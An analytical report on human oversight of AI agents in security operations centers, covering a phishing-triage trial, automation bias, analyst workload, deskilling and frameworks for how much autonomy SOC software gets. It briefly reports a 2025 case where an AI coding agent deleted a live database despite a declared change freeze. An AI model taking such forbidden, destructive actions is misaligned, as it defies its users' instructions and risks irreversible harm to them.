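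The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create some errors. To create a wrong clearance, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached a believable explanation. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 received the explanation that the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained five malicious emails, four that the agent had flagged and one that it appeared to have cleared, and 20 harmless emails, 19 that it had cleared and one that it appeared to have flagged. Bono told the aware group to expect malicious verdicts to be right 80% of the time and harmless verdicts 95% of the time, which matched the rates in the queue.

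#### The productivity result

Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Bono calculated this figure for a SOC where the agent makes no mistakes and analysts see only the emails it flags. The product already hides cleared emails from analysts. About 88% of the reported emails in the sample were harmless, so hiding them raises the share of malicious emails in the queue roughly 8.5 times before an analyst opens any. If the agent is right only 80% of the time and a fifth of the emails are malicious, the factor falls to 3.1.

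Bono compared the aware and blind groups and attributed 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to the agent's handling of the queue and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. The 83% comes from skipping the emails that the agent clears. The paper's summary attributes it to prioritizing the queue, but a better order alone couldn't have produced it, because analysts would still have to read every email.

The trial's accuracy result has a similar cause. Bono reports a 77% improvement in the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks analysts catch with the share of their malicious verdicts that are right. With a perfect agent, analysts receive only malicious emails, so they can't raise a false alarm. In the control group, only 42% of malicious verdicts were right.

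#### Accuracy by the agent's verdict

The results for each kind of email say more about human review. The table gives the share that analysts judged correctly.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% | No |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 86% | 65% | Yes |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 46% | 52% | No |
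| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 54% | 83% | Yes |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the attack emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17% of such emails. But seeing the verdict also made analysts much less likely to raise a false alarm over a harmless email that the agent had correctly cleared.

On the emails that the agent wrongly flagged, the two groups' error rates didn't differ significantly. Bono concludes that analysts were not approving the malicious verdicts without judgement. The evidence for this is weak, because each analyst saw only one such email, which left about 50 answers in each group. With so few answers, the agent's flag could have raised the error rate by as much as 25 percentage points without producing a statistically significant difference.

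The result on wrongly cleared attacks is also based on one email per analyst, but the gap is large enough to be convincing, with a plausible range of about 12 to 46 percentage points. The verdict may not explain the whole gap, because the aware group always saw the cleared emails after the flagged ones, while the control group saw them in random order. Bono doesn't report the blind group's results on these emails, which would separate the effect of the verdict from that of the order.

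Bono adds that aware analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, and takes this as a further sign that they were investigating. However, the published times are inconsistent. Bono gives the aware group's times as 2.8 seconds per malicious email, 1.8 seconds per harmless one and 50.5 seconds per email overall, but the overall average must lie between the first two figures. The times are consistent if the first two are minutes per email and the third is minutes for the whole queue, because five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 come to 50 minutes. The same is true of the control group's times. The most likely explanation is that the units were mislabelled and analysts took about two minutes per email.

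### Whether analysts should see the emails an agent clears

Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has cleared. Analysts mostly agree with the agent's clearances, so in Bono's view these reviews take up time and add little protection. But the aware group still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared. How much protection review adds depends on how many attacks the agent clears.

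Suppose the agent catches 80% of attacks, as it appeared to do in the trial. Analysts who see only the flagged emails confirm 88% of the attacks among them, so the SOC detects 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70% of all attacks. If they also review the cleared emails with the verdicts visible, they catch 54% of the attacks the agent missed. That adds about 11 percentage points, bringing detection to about 81%.

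The cost is easier to see with whole numbers. Bono notes that large companies can receive hundreds or thousands of reported emails a week. Suppose one company receives 1,000, of which 120 are malicious, and its agent catches 80% of the attacks and is right in 80% of its flags. Applying the analysts' accuracy from the trial gives these results:

| Arrangement | Emails analysts review | Attacks caught, of 120 | Harmless emails treated as attacks |
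|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 96 (80%) | 24 |
| Analysts review only flagged emails | 120 | 84 (70%) | 13 |
| Analysts review everything and see the verdicts | 1,000 | 97 (81%) | 133 |
| Analysts review everything without an agent | 1,000 | 99 (82%) | 311 |

Reviewing the 880 cleared emails catches 13 more attacks. At 1.8 minutes per email, the review takes about 26 hours, or two hours of an analyst's time for each extra attack caught. It also produces about 120 more false alarms, each of which will take more time to resolve or keep a legitimate email from an employee.

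Spending two hours to stop an attack that could give an intruder a working password seems reasonable, at least for an organisation with enough staff. The time required per attack rises as the agent improves. If the agent caught 95% of attacks, only six of the 120 would be among the cleared emails, and analysts would spend about eight hours for each one they found. A SOC therefore needs to know its agent's miss rate on its own email to decide whether the review is worth the time.

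For the product that Bono tested, 80% was a realistic assumption. The paper's pessimistic case combines it with a high share of malicious email, but the paper also reports that 80% closely matches Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples. The trial preceded the product's general release, and later versions may miss fewer attacks.

The trial doesn't establish Bono's further finding that skipping the cleared emails causes no loss of protection. With an 80% agent, detection averaged 70% in the aware group and 79% in the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a loss of 4 points, which is not statistically significant. But the example of an acceptable change given at the outset is 3 points either way, and a trial of this size can't show that the true loss is that small.

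Having analysts review flagged emails also reduces the number of attacks caught, from the 96 the agent would catch alone to 84. The analysts remove 11 false alarms but also reject about 12 real attacks. This is a poor trade if flagged emails are simply moved to quarantine, where someone can retrieve them later. Review makes more sense if the response to a flag would shut down something the business needs.

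A company could instead accept the agent's flags without review and have analysts check only the emails it cleared, which is the reverse of how the product works. On the same assumptions, the company would catch 109 of the 120 attacks, or 91%, with 144 false alarms. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and analysts might become careless when about 97% of the emails they review are harmless.

All these figures depend on the trial's few planted errors. The 54% comes from one answer per analyst, so the gain from reviewing cleared emails could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 13 points. The participants also came from outside Microsoft and did not know the employees who had reported the emails or the company's usual correspondents. An in-house analyst might recognise a supplier's monthly invoice, or know that the company has never dealt with the supposed sender. The trial therefore measured human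 review without local knowledge, its best-supported advantage.

### Whether analysts and machines make different mistakes

If an agent misses 20% of attacks and an analyst independently misses 17%, only about 3% escape both. Review is much less useful if they tend to miss the same attacks. The Microsoft trial can't show how often that happens, because Bono chose the attacks that the agent would appear to miss. The control group caught 83% of those attacks and 82% of the ones the agent had flagged, as one would expect when both sets come from the same pool of emails.

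An agent's real misses could be easier or harder for people to catch. The agent might miss the most skilful phishing, which would fool many analysts too. Or it might clear an email that is technically clean but makes a request with no business sense, which an analyst would notice at once. A SOC can measure how many of these misses people catch by having analysts judge a sample of real cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdicts.

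The trial shows that visible verdicts make analysts' mistakes more like the agent's. This clearly supports Ghanem's condition that an approver should form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. But judging without the verdict can lead to more false alarms. The control group wrongly called 35% of correctly cleared emails malicious, compared with 14% in the aware group. An analyst could avoid some of these errors by recording a first judgement, then looking at the verdict and giving reasons for any change, though Bono didn't test this sequence.

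Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, found a similar convergence in a much smaller study. They gave security tasks to 21 master's students, 11 without an LLM and 10 who could use any LLM they liked. The LLM group did better on most of the easy and medium tasks. For instance, 88% of the LLM group recognised that one harmless email wasn't phishing, compared with 18% of the others.

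The hard tasks included matching four defences to four kinds of threat. According to the paper's chart, everyone in the LLM group matched redundancy (keeping spare systems and copies) to ransomware, and deception technology, such as decoy servers, to long-running targeted intrusions. The unaided students spread their choices for both defences across all four threats. On a related question, whose answer was threat intelligence sharing, several LLM users chose a wrong defence. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that the model's guidance didn't make the distinctions clear.

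This is only weak evidence that people follow wrong advice on hard tasks. The failure comes mainly from one question, the groups were tiny, and the paper's text describes the redundancy answers differently from its chart. The study also didn't test an LLM working alone, so the wrong answers may have been the students' own. Still, the uniform answers are a warning that ten people who consult similar models don't provide ten independent opinions.

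How much analysts defer to an AI tool may also depend on their first experiences with it. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people triaging a series of simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. People who saw it give correct advice early on often began accepting its advice almost automatically, while those who saw early errors kept overriding it even after its advice improved. Assertive wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whatever its quality.

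These findings need confirmation. Some participants weren't SOC analysts, and the paper's description of the sample doesn't give its size. The paper also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which is hard to reconcile with a comparison between people who saw early errors and people who didn't.

The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance as the most serious of five LLM risks, above invented facts and data leaks, and a few admitted that they don't always check the output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and explanations that sound convincing even when they are wrong. Most want LLMs to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The Microsoft trial gives some support to the preference for false alarms, since the agent's verdict clearly impaired analysts' judgement only on attacks it had cleared.

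### Questioning how an alert frames a case

No experiment described here tests whether analysts notice that an alert raises the wrong question. Bono's participants had to choose between malicious and harmless, and the Cloud Security Alliance scored its participants against ideal responses prepared by experts. Neither study would have given an analyst credit for realising that five reported emails belonged to one campaign, or that the real fault was a badly designed payment process.

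Answers to the open-ended questions in the study by Pekaric and colleagues give some indication of what people add. A few unaided students proposed measures that the LLM group didn't mention, such as signing in by fingerprint or placing the email server in a separate part of the network. One also suggested publicly displaying a phishing victim's mistake, which would probably discourage staff from reporting mistakes. The LLM group's answers were broader overall, and only that group suggested reviewing the incident afterwards.

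Interviewees defended human judgement by pointing to new kinds of attack. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that an LLM can't detect a sophisticated group that uses tools nobody has seen before. A security chief thought this mattered less, because the attacks on their organisation had stayed largely the same for five to ten years. Both may be right, since a SOC can see familiar attacks every week and still suffer its worst loss from an unfamiliar one. But nobody has shown that analysts under time pressure recognise new attacks reliably, so this is the least tested claim for human review.

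### Keeping skills and training new analysts

Any benefit from review depends on analysts who can investigate without the machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can weaken that ability. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. But people lose skills that they don't practise, so they may be poorly prepared to take over when they are needed. Bainbridge also observed that the operators of her time had learned the work by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

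One analyst also predicted to Thurner and colleagues that SOCs would eventually have a generation of staff who couldn't work without LLMs, comparing the tools to satellite navigation and asking how many people can still read a map.

The Microsoft trial offers slight evidence that practice matters. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors did. Bono suggests this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing. If so, a senior analyst who supervises an agent may be worse at the task than the junior analysts the agent replaced.

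Nobody has published a field measurement that would settle whether SOC analysts lose skill when they use AI. The nearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Sánchez cites a 2025 Polish study that looked at examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes between the two periods could explain the fall, and Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs confirmation.

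A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), didn't confirm it. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. After adjusting for which doctor performed each examination, the rates before and after AI were almost the same. The six experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly at any stage. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

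These results transfer only partly to a SOC. The doctors still performed every examination, while an analyst whose software closes alerts no longer investigates them. Analysts could therefore lose more skill than the doctors did. But spotting a polyp is a visual skill, and investigating an intrusion depends more on reasoning and knowledge of systems, which may fade at a different rate. The Norwegian trial is more informative about training. The less experienced doctors did better while the AI was on but didn't keep the improvement, so its help didn't teach them to do the task alone.

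Most analysts learn the job in triage, and tier 2 posts call for several years' experience. A SOC that gives all its tier 1 work to software and stops hiring juniors will not run short of mid-level analysts until a few years later, because its existing juniors will move up first. It can then try to hire trained people from elsewhere, but this fails if every SOC does the same.

Tier 1 work may not be the best training, however. Closing hundreds of similar false alarms probably teaches a junior less than working through a few real intrusions with a senior colleague. AI can also help with teaching. One company in the interviews uses an LLM to write training material and test new analysts, and reports much faster onboarding. Another gives juniors a searchable knowledge base for their questions, which frees senior staff for other work. Neither account shows whether those juniors can tell when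 the tool is wrong. Thurner and colleagues point out a conflict between some practitioners' view that LLMs help juniors most and others' view that only experts can reliably spot LLM errors.

A SOC could have junior analysts investigate a share of alerts before seeing the software's verdict. Prophet Security's survey found a median of about 100 alerts a day, and *SherAgent* reports 10 to 20 minutes per alert, so investigating a tenth of them would take roughly two to three hours a day. This would give the juniors regular practice and the SOC an independent check on the alerts its software closes. A senior analyst would need to settle disagreements between the juniors and the software, because juniors who simply corrected their answers to match the software would also learn its mistakes.

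## How much review people can do

Human review can only help if analysts have time to do it. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to review each alert at the SOC that receives 2,000 a day. Reviewing all of them would take 500 hours of work a day, while reviewing only the 118 that the software flags would take about 30.

Staffing estimates have to allow for analysts' other work. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), a paper on managing alert backlogs, assumes that analysts plan to spend 80% of a shift on alerts, or 6.4 hours out of eight. On that basis, reviewing the flagged alerts takes about five analysts a day, which means employing about seven to cover weekends too. Full review takes about 110 employees. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is 2 to 10 people.

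SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by an AI vendor, similarly calculates that spending 10 minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. The arithmetic is right, but many SOCs receive far fewer alerts. At the median of about 100 a day in Prophet Security's survey, full review takes 25 hours, or about four analysts a day, which some organisations could afford.

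The 15-minute figure is an assumption. Casoria and colleagues found no standard way to measure the effort an alert takes, and most industry figures measure elapsed time instead of work. Flagged alerts are probably harder than average. If each took 30 minutes, the time the same team assumes for a medium-severity alert, the 118 alerts would need 59 hours of work a day.

### When volume doubles and staffing doesn't

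If the number of flagged alerts doubles and the team stays the same size, analysts must either spend less time on each alert or leave some unreviewed. The table is based on an assumed total of 29.5 analyst hours a day for alerts.

| Alerts to review per day | Minutes per alert if analysts review all of them | Alerts left over per day at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | 15 | 0 |
| 236 | 7.5 | 118 |
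| 472 | 3.75 | 354 |
| 2,000 (no filtering) | 0.9 | 1,882 |

Halving the time per alert can cut the time left for investigation by more than half. Casoria and colleagues assume that triage takes 20% of the effort, analysis 50% and documentation 30%. For a 15-minute alert, that leaves 10.5 minutes for triage and analysis and 4.5 for documentation. If the total falls to 7.5 minutes but documentation still takes 4.5, only 3 minutes remain to decide whether the alert is an attack.

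A team can handle a temporary surge in alerts. According to *Two Can Play That Game*, managers would first use the 20% of analysts' time not normally spent on alerts, then help with the backlog themselves, then call in extra analysts. The first step raises capacity by a quarter, which isn't enough if volume has doubled. The paper's model also has very little spare capacity in normal operation. Analysts can process 1,920 alerts an hour and 1,919 arrive, so the queue stays stable but averages 1,175 alerts. If arrivals stayed even slightly above capacity, the queue would keep growing.

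Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the time it takes to review each one properly, and C is the time reviewers have available. When V × L exceeds C, some items go unreviewed or all get a less thorough review. Naito developed the formula for fields such as patent examination and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis, but the basic constraint applies to any team.

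The best evidence that people review less thoroughly when they have less time also comes from patents. Naito cites research on examiners who were allowed fewer hours per application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The work cited here includes no comparable study of SOC analysts, so it is unknown how much accuracy they lose when their time is cut.

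Hiring may only postpone the problem. Naito calculates that doubling a fixed capacity delays overload by 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year. Intruders can also raise the workload deliberately. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, describe attacks that flood a SIEM with harmless signals to wear down analysts' attention before the real intrusion.

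### A model of how much to review

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, propose a model of what happens as analysts review a larger share of alerts. The paper is a preprint from September 2026. Its parameters are illustrative, and nobody has tested the model against data from a real SOC. It has two formulas:

Final detection = P_D × [p × d_H + (1 − p)]

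Final false alarms = P_F × [p × f_H + (1 − p)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- P_D is the probability that the detection tools flag an attack, set at 0.984.
- P_F is the probability that the tools flag harmless activity, set at 0.143.
- p is the share of flagged alerts that analysts review. It equals their capacity divided by the number of alerts, up to a maximum of 1.
- d_H is the probability that an analyst who reviews a real attack recognises it, set at 0.90.
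- f_H is the probability that an analyst who reviews a false alarm mistakes it for an attack, set at 0.05.

The term 1 − p stands for the alerts that no analyst reviews. The model assumes that the system treats all of them as attacks and that its response always works.

As the reviewed share rises from 12% to 100%, detection falls from 0.971 to 0.885 and false alarms fall from 0.126 to 0.007. Detection falls because the analysts wrongly dismiss 10% of the attacks they review, all of which the system would otherwise have stopped. The Microsoft phishing trial implied a similar loss when analysts checked the agent's flags.

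### Why the model has no best share in the middle

In Aljumaily and colleagues' formulas, each additional percentage point of review lowers detection by about 0.1 percentage points and false alarms by about 0.14, however much is already reviewed. Detection is therefore highest with no review, and false alarms are lowest with full review. These formulas don't support the paper's conclusion that the best amount of review is an "interior optimum", somewhere between none and all.

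Weighing missed attacks against false alarms also favors either no review or full review. At the attack rate the paper assumes, 10,000 events include 200 attacks. Full review would miss about 20 more of them than no review but remove about 1,330 false alarms, or roughly 67 for each additional missed attack. If a missed attack is worse than 67 false alarms, the SOC should review nothing, and if it is less bad, the SOC should review everything. A fixed cost per review would change the number 67, but the best share to review would still be none or all, except at the exact break-even point, where every share would be equally good.

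The paper also poses a separate problem of how suspicious an alert should be before the AI passes it to an analyst. The best threshold can lie somewhere between passing on every alert and passing on none, because lowering the threshold brings in more and more harmless alerts for each additional attack. But the paper doesn't solve this problem in any of its three experiments.

### What happens to the alerts nobody reviews

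The model's result also depends on the system acting on every unreviewed alert. In many SOCs, unreviewed alerts wait in a queue instead. In the arrangement *REFINE* describes, any false alarm that the software doesn't close stays in the human queue. If unreviewed alerts wait indefinitely, or if software closes them, the term 1 − p disappears and detection becomes P_D × p × d_H, so more review raises detection.

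| Share reviewed | Detection if the system acts on the rest | Detection if the rest are closed or left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.106 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.221 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.885 |

The middle column gives the paper's figures, and the last column uses the same parameters with the changed assumption. The two columns are identical under full review because the changed assumption affects only unreviewed alerts.

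An intermediate case is more realistic, because automatic responses sometimes fail. For instance, software might disable the payroll administrator's account while the intruder keeps working through a second one. Let a be the probability that acting on an unreviewed attack alert stops the attack. If detection counts only attacks that the SOC both recognises and stops, and analysts' responses always work, then detection becomes P_D × [p × d_H + (1 − p) × a]. More review raises detection whenever d_H is greater than a. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable response would favour more review, but they describe this as a gradual shift in the optimum. In their model, the amount of review that maximises detection would instead jump from none to full as a falls below 0.90.

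Closing alerts can keep analysts from seeing real attacks. In Canale's simulation, the language model removed up to 44% of the attack cases from the analysts' queue. An analyst may still reach a waiting alert in time, but intruders can move quickly. SANS Institute cites an average of 48 minutes for "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to others. *Two Can Play That Game* treated an average wait of an hour for analysis as acceptable. After a wait that long, the analyst may still reach a correct verdict, but the intruder may already have spread.

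### Choosing which alerts to review

The model assumes that analysts pick alerts to review at random, which Aljumaily and colleagues list as a limitation. If analysts instead chose which alerts to review, the best share to review could fall somewhere between none and all.

Suppose the triage software sorts its 118 flagged alerts, 19 of them attacks, into two groups. It rates 20 alerts as nearly certain, and 14 of these are attacks. It rates the other 98 as more doubtful, and 5 of these are attacks. Suppose also that the system acts on anything analysts don't review, that analysts are as accurate as in the model, and that a missed attack is as bad as 20 false alarms.

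Reviewing the doubtful group removes about 88 false alarms and loses half an attack on average, which is clearly worthwhile. Reviewing the nearly certain group removes about 6 false alarms but loses 1.4 attacks, which does more harm than good. The best policy is therefore to have analysts review the 98 doubtful alerts, or 83% of the total, and let the system act on the rest.

The order in which analysts should review alerts depends on what happens to the ones they don't review. If the system acts on unreviewed alerts, analysts should start with those most likely to be false alarms. If unreviewed alerts wait or get closed, analysts should start with those most likely to be attacks. A SOC that changed how it handles unreviewed alerts without reordering its queue would have analysts spend their time on the wrong cases.

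A good ranking can help a team with limited time find many more attacks. Canale estimated that a team investigating only the ten highest-scored cases each day would find 46% of attacks if the scoring passed suspicion between linked accounts and devices, but 25% if it used well-tuned detection rules. Even with ranking, limited review time still restricts what a team can find. When Canale increased the simulated company's staff and traffic tenfold, the share of attacks one system found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%.

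A poor ranking of alerts can lead analysts to miss more attacks than random selection would. *CT0* (2026) reports a test of a security-trained model on about 1.6 million alerts, combined into 47,064 groups. If analysts had time to review about a quarter of the groups, the model's ranking would have shown them 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. A ranking based only on alert counts would have shown them 42.4%, and random selection about a quarter. A SOC should therefore test its ranking against random selection before relying on it.

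### Accuracy that falls with workload

The model also treats analysts' accuracy as constant, however much they review. Guidetti and colleagues report that a trained analyst's ability to spot threats can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. The evidence comes from a laboratory study of 20 military and civilian participants, who watched for three memorised network addresses and for traffic crossing a line on a graph. Real investigations are more varied, so the decline may differ. Guidetti and colleagues found only three laboratory tasks that simulate this kind of work. According to *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, a paper on a newer task, the decline is worse when information arrives faster.

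If people's accuracy falls as their workload grows, dividing decisions between people and AI can work better than leaving them all to either. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated this with image-classification tasks in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. On one task, the AI was right 65% of the time, while the simulated people's accuracy peaked at between 80% and 100%, then fell to between 40% and 50% as they tired. Giving people some cases while they were fresh and leaving the rest to the AI therefore worked better than using either alone, but this result follows largely from the fatigue curves that Zhang and colleagues assumed. The experiment shows how a split can be the best arrangement, but a SOC can't use it to work out how many cases its own analysts should review.

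A simple calculation can help a SOC decide whether to review all its alerts quickly or some of them carefully. Suppose a team has time to spend 15 minutes on each of half its alerts or 7.5 minutes on each of them all, and unreviewed alerts get no response. If analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review for 15 minutes and choose alerts at random, they catch 45% of all attacks. Quick review is then better if analysts recognise more than 45% of attacks in 7.5 minutes. But if a good ranking puts 80% of the attacks in the half that analysts review, careful review catches 72%, and quick review is better only if it catches more than that. A SOC could estimate the recognition rates for 15 and 7.5 minutes by testing analysts on past cases with known answers under each time limit.

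### Putting the limit into the design

Requiring human review of every alert doesn't set how long each review should take. Staffing and the number of alerts then determine the time available, without anyone choosing it. If the SOC with 29.5 analyst-hours reviewed all 2,000 alerts, each would get 53 seconds, which is enough for little more than hurried approval.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the workload exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the AI agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing agents down suits those that ask permission to do routine work, but during an intrusion the delay gives the intruder more time. Adding reviewers is also difficult at short notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even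 as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that staffing was the challenge practitioners named most often in the 2026 SANS survey, though only 14% chose it.

A SOC therefore needs to decide in advance which alerts will go without human review when there are too many, and what will happen to those alerts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents one possible approach, developed for fraud detection. It assigns cases to particular analysts according to their likely errors, the cost of each kind of error and how many cases each person can handle. The tests used simulated analysts, so the method still needs a trial with real ones.

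A security operations center (SOC) can state in its alert policy how many alerts its staff can review. On a night shift, one analyst with 6.4 hours for alerts can review about 25 at 15 minutes each. The policy should also state what the software does with any alerts beyond that number, such as isolating a laptop until morning or waking a second analyst if the alert concerns the payroll system.

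## Which decisions belong to which layer, and how cases are passed up

Before a SOC can write a rule for alerts that no analyst will reach, it has to decide which actions its software may take alone. An alert's severity doesn't determine this. Disconnecting a laptop and disconnecting a payroll server may take the same command, but disconnecting the laptop by mistake delays one employee for an hour, while disconnecting the server by mistake can stop a company from paying its staff. Ghanem therefore classifies actions instead of alerts, using five criteria to determine how much autonomy software may have for each kind of action.

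### The five criteria

The definitions in the table are Ghanem's, and the actions illustrate them.

| Criterion | What it measures | Favours automation | Favours a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How much harm a wrong action does | Blocking one advertising site | Shutting down the payroll system on the eve of payday |
| Reversibility | Whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action | Moving an email to quarantine | Wiping a laptop |
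| Time-criticality | How the time available compares with the time a competent reviewer needs | Cutting off a computer that is copying out customer records | Deleting an account that a former employee left behind |
| Verifiability | Whether something independent of the model can check the decision | Deleting a file that matches a published list of malware | Deciding that a night-time download is an ordinary pay run |
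| Adversarial exposure | Whether an attacker can shape the inputs, or the action changes the defences themselves | Looking up an account's owner in the staff register | Retraining a detection model on last week's alerts |

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five, because a mistake that someone can undo does limited harm. In a 2025 trial of an AI coding platform, for example, an agent deleted a live database although the users had declared a freeze on changes. The users could recover the data because the platform had kept a snapshot.

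An analyst can approve an action only if there is enough time to review the case first. If an intruder will finish copying the payroll records in five minutes and the review takes 15, the SOC must either let the software act within limits without approval or accept that the copying will finish.

Verifiability requires a check from outside the model, so the model's own confidence doesn't count as one. Exposure covers two risks: an intruder may write some of the text the software reads, and may also influence the data a detection model learns from. The second risk is greater because a corrupted model affects every later decision.

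### From criteria to levels of autonomy

Ghanem turns the criteria into a rule that sets the highest level of autonomy for each action. At L0, which is below the levels in the table, a person does the work by hand.

| Level | What happens | When the rule allows it |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The software acts, and people learn of it later or not at all | Undoing the action is automatic and fast, consequences are low, an independent check exists and exposure is low |
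| L3 | The software acts inside an envelope while a person can stop it | There is too little time for review, and the action is reversible or checkable; or it meets all the L4 conditions but one |
| L2 | The software prepares the action and a person approves it | The action is serious or hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
| L1 | The software advises, and a person decides and acts | The decision is hard to check, and it is serious or exposed to attackers |

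Some decisions always stay with people, including whether to change an envelope, retrain or replace a model, switch off a security control or sign off an incident.

Ghanem doesn't explain which row applies when an action fits two. Disabling the payroll administrator's account is urgent and reversible, which allows L3. But no independent check can quickly establish that she is an intruder, and a real intruder can shape the evidence, which points to L1. Ghanem's examples suggest that urgency and reversibility take priority, since they include temporarily blocking a network address at L3 even though attackers can influence which addresses look suspicious. A SOC that adopts the rule should state this priority.

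Alert closure is harder to assign to a layer. Ghanem allows software to enrich, merge and rank alerts at L4 and lists alert triage among the tasks ready for more autonomy, but doesn't include closure in the worked examples. A closed alert can be reopened, but people rarely have a reason to do so, and a wrong closure can hide a serious attack. The decision is also hard to check and vulnerable to manipulation. On the stated criteria, a person should therefore approve most closures.

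The software can reasonably close an alert, however, if an independent record confirms the harmless explanation, such as when an alert about network scanning matches the time and address of a scan that the IT department scheduled. AIDA's requirement for positive evidence before closure, described earlier, is similar, although that evidence need not come from an independent source.

### Three classes for a regulated SOC

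Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose a simpler scheme for financial firms. They sort actions into three classes according to the approval each needs:

- **No approval.** The agent may look up information, summarise, triage and take other reversible steps of this kind.
- **An analyst's countersignature.** This covers medium-impact actions, reversible containment and drafts of notices to a regulator.
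- **Named approval with a recorded reason.** This covers actions that are severe, hard to reverse or legally binding, that affect customers, or that contain an attack at the cost of side effects.

In one worked example, an email appears to impersonate a client and requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the case as medium severity with a confidence of 0.71, and recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, so the workflow stops until an analyst countersigns.

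This protects the client from a mistaken hold, but in the example the money can leave while the agent waits for a signature. A bank could instead let the agent hold the payment briefly and require a signature to release it. All containment under this scheme has the same problem, because even reversible containment needs a countersignature. In the payroll case, the download would continue until the night analyst responded.

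Another weakness is that the main LLM agent chooses the class, based on the action's type, severity and reversibility and on the agent's own confidence. An agent that misjudges a case may therefore also misjudge who should review it.

The planned test of this routing could miss the most dangerous errors. Fatouros and colleagues would accept a macro-F1 score of 0.9, which averages accuracy over the three classes. Suppose the test has ten actions in each class, and the agent sends two that need named approval to the class that needs none. If everything else is correct, the score is about 0.93. The agent would pass, although a fifth of the most serious actions would run without approval. A SOC should set a separate limit for that error.

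### Levels based on trust, and agents with roles

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* has five levels, from manual work at Level 0 to minimal oversight at Level 4. At Level 2, for instance, software prepares to isolate a critical server but waits for an analyst. At Level 3, it removes phishing emails and isolates computers while analysts supervise. A formula sets the amount of autonomy, A:

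A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is analysts' trust in the software, each between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much complexity and risk count. Trust depends on the software's explainability, past performance and uncertainty.

If complexity and risk are each weighted 0.5, a task with a complexity of 0.5, a risk of 0.9 and a trust of 0.5 has an autonomy of 0.65, which falls in a gap between the ranges for Levels 2 and 3. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy reaches 0.93, which is Level 4. With complete trust, autonomy is 1 however risky the task. The formula has no term for reversibility or urgency, so it treats wiping a laptop and isolating it alike if they score the same for complexity and risk. It can illustrate how trust might matter, but a SOC shouldn't use it to grant permissions.

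The framework also conflicts with Ghanem on who should update detection models. Its example of Level 4 includes software that continuously updates its own models, but Ghanem reserves that decision for humans because attackers can tamper with the data.

In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues define four roles that give AI agents different degrees of autonomy. An Assistant recommends or summarises but never acts alone. An Auto-Pilot carries out scripted actions in routine, high-volume work. A Companion reasons through a case with an analyst. An Operator can make and carry out decisions, such as urgent containment, within delegated limits.

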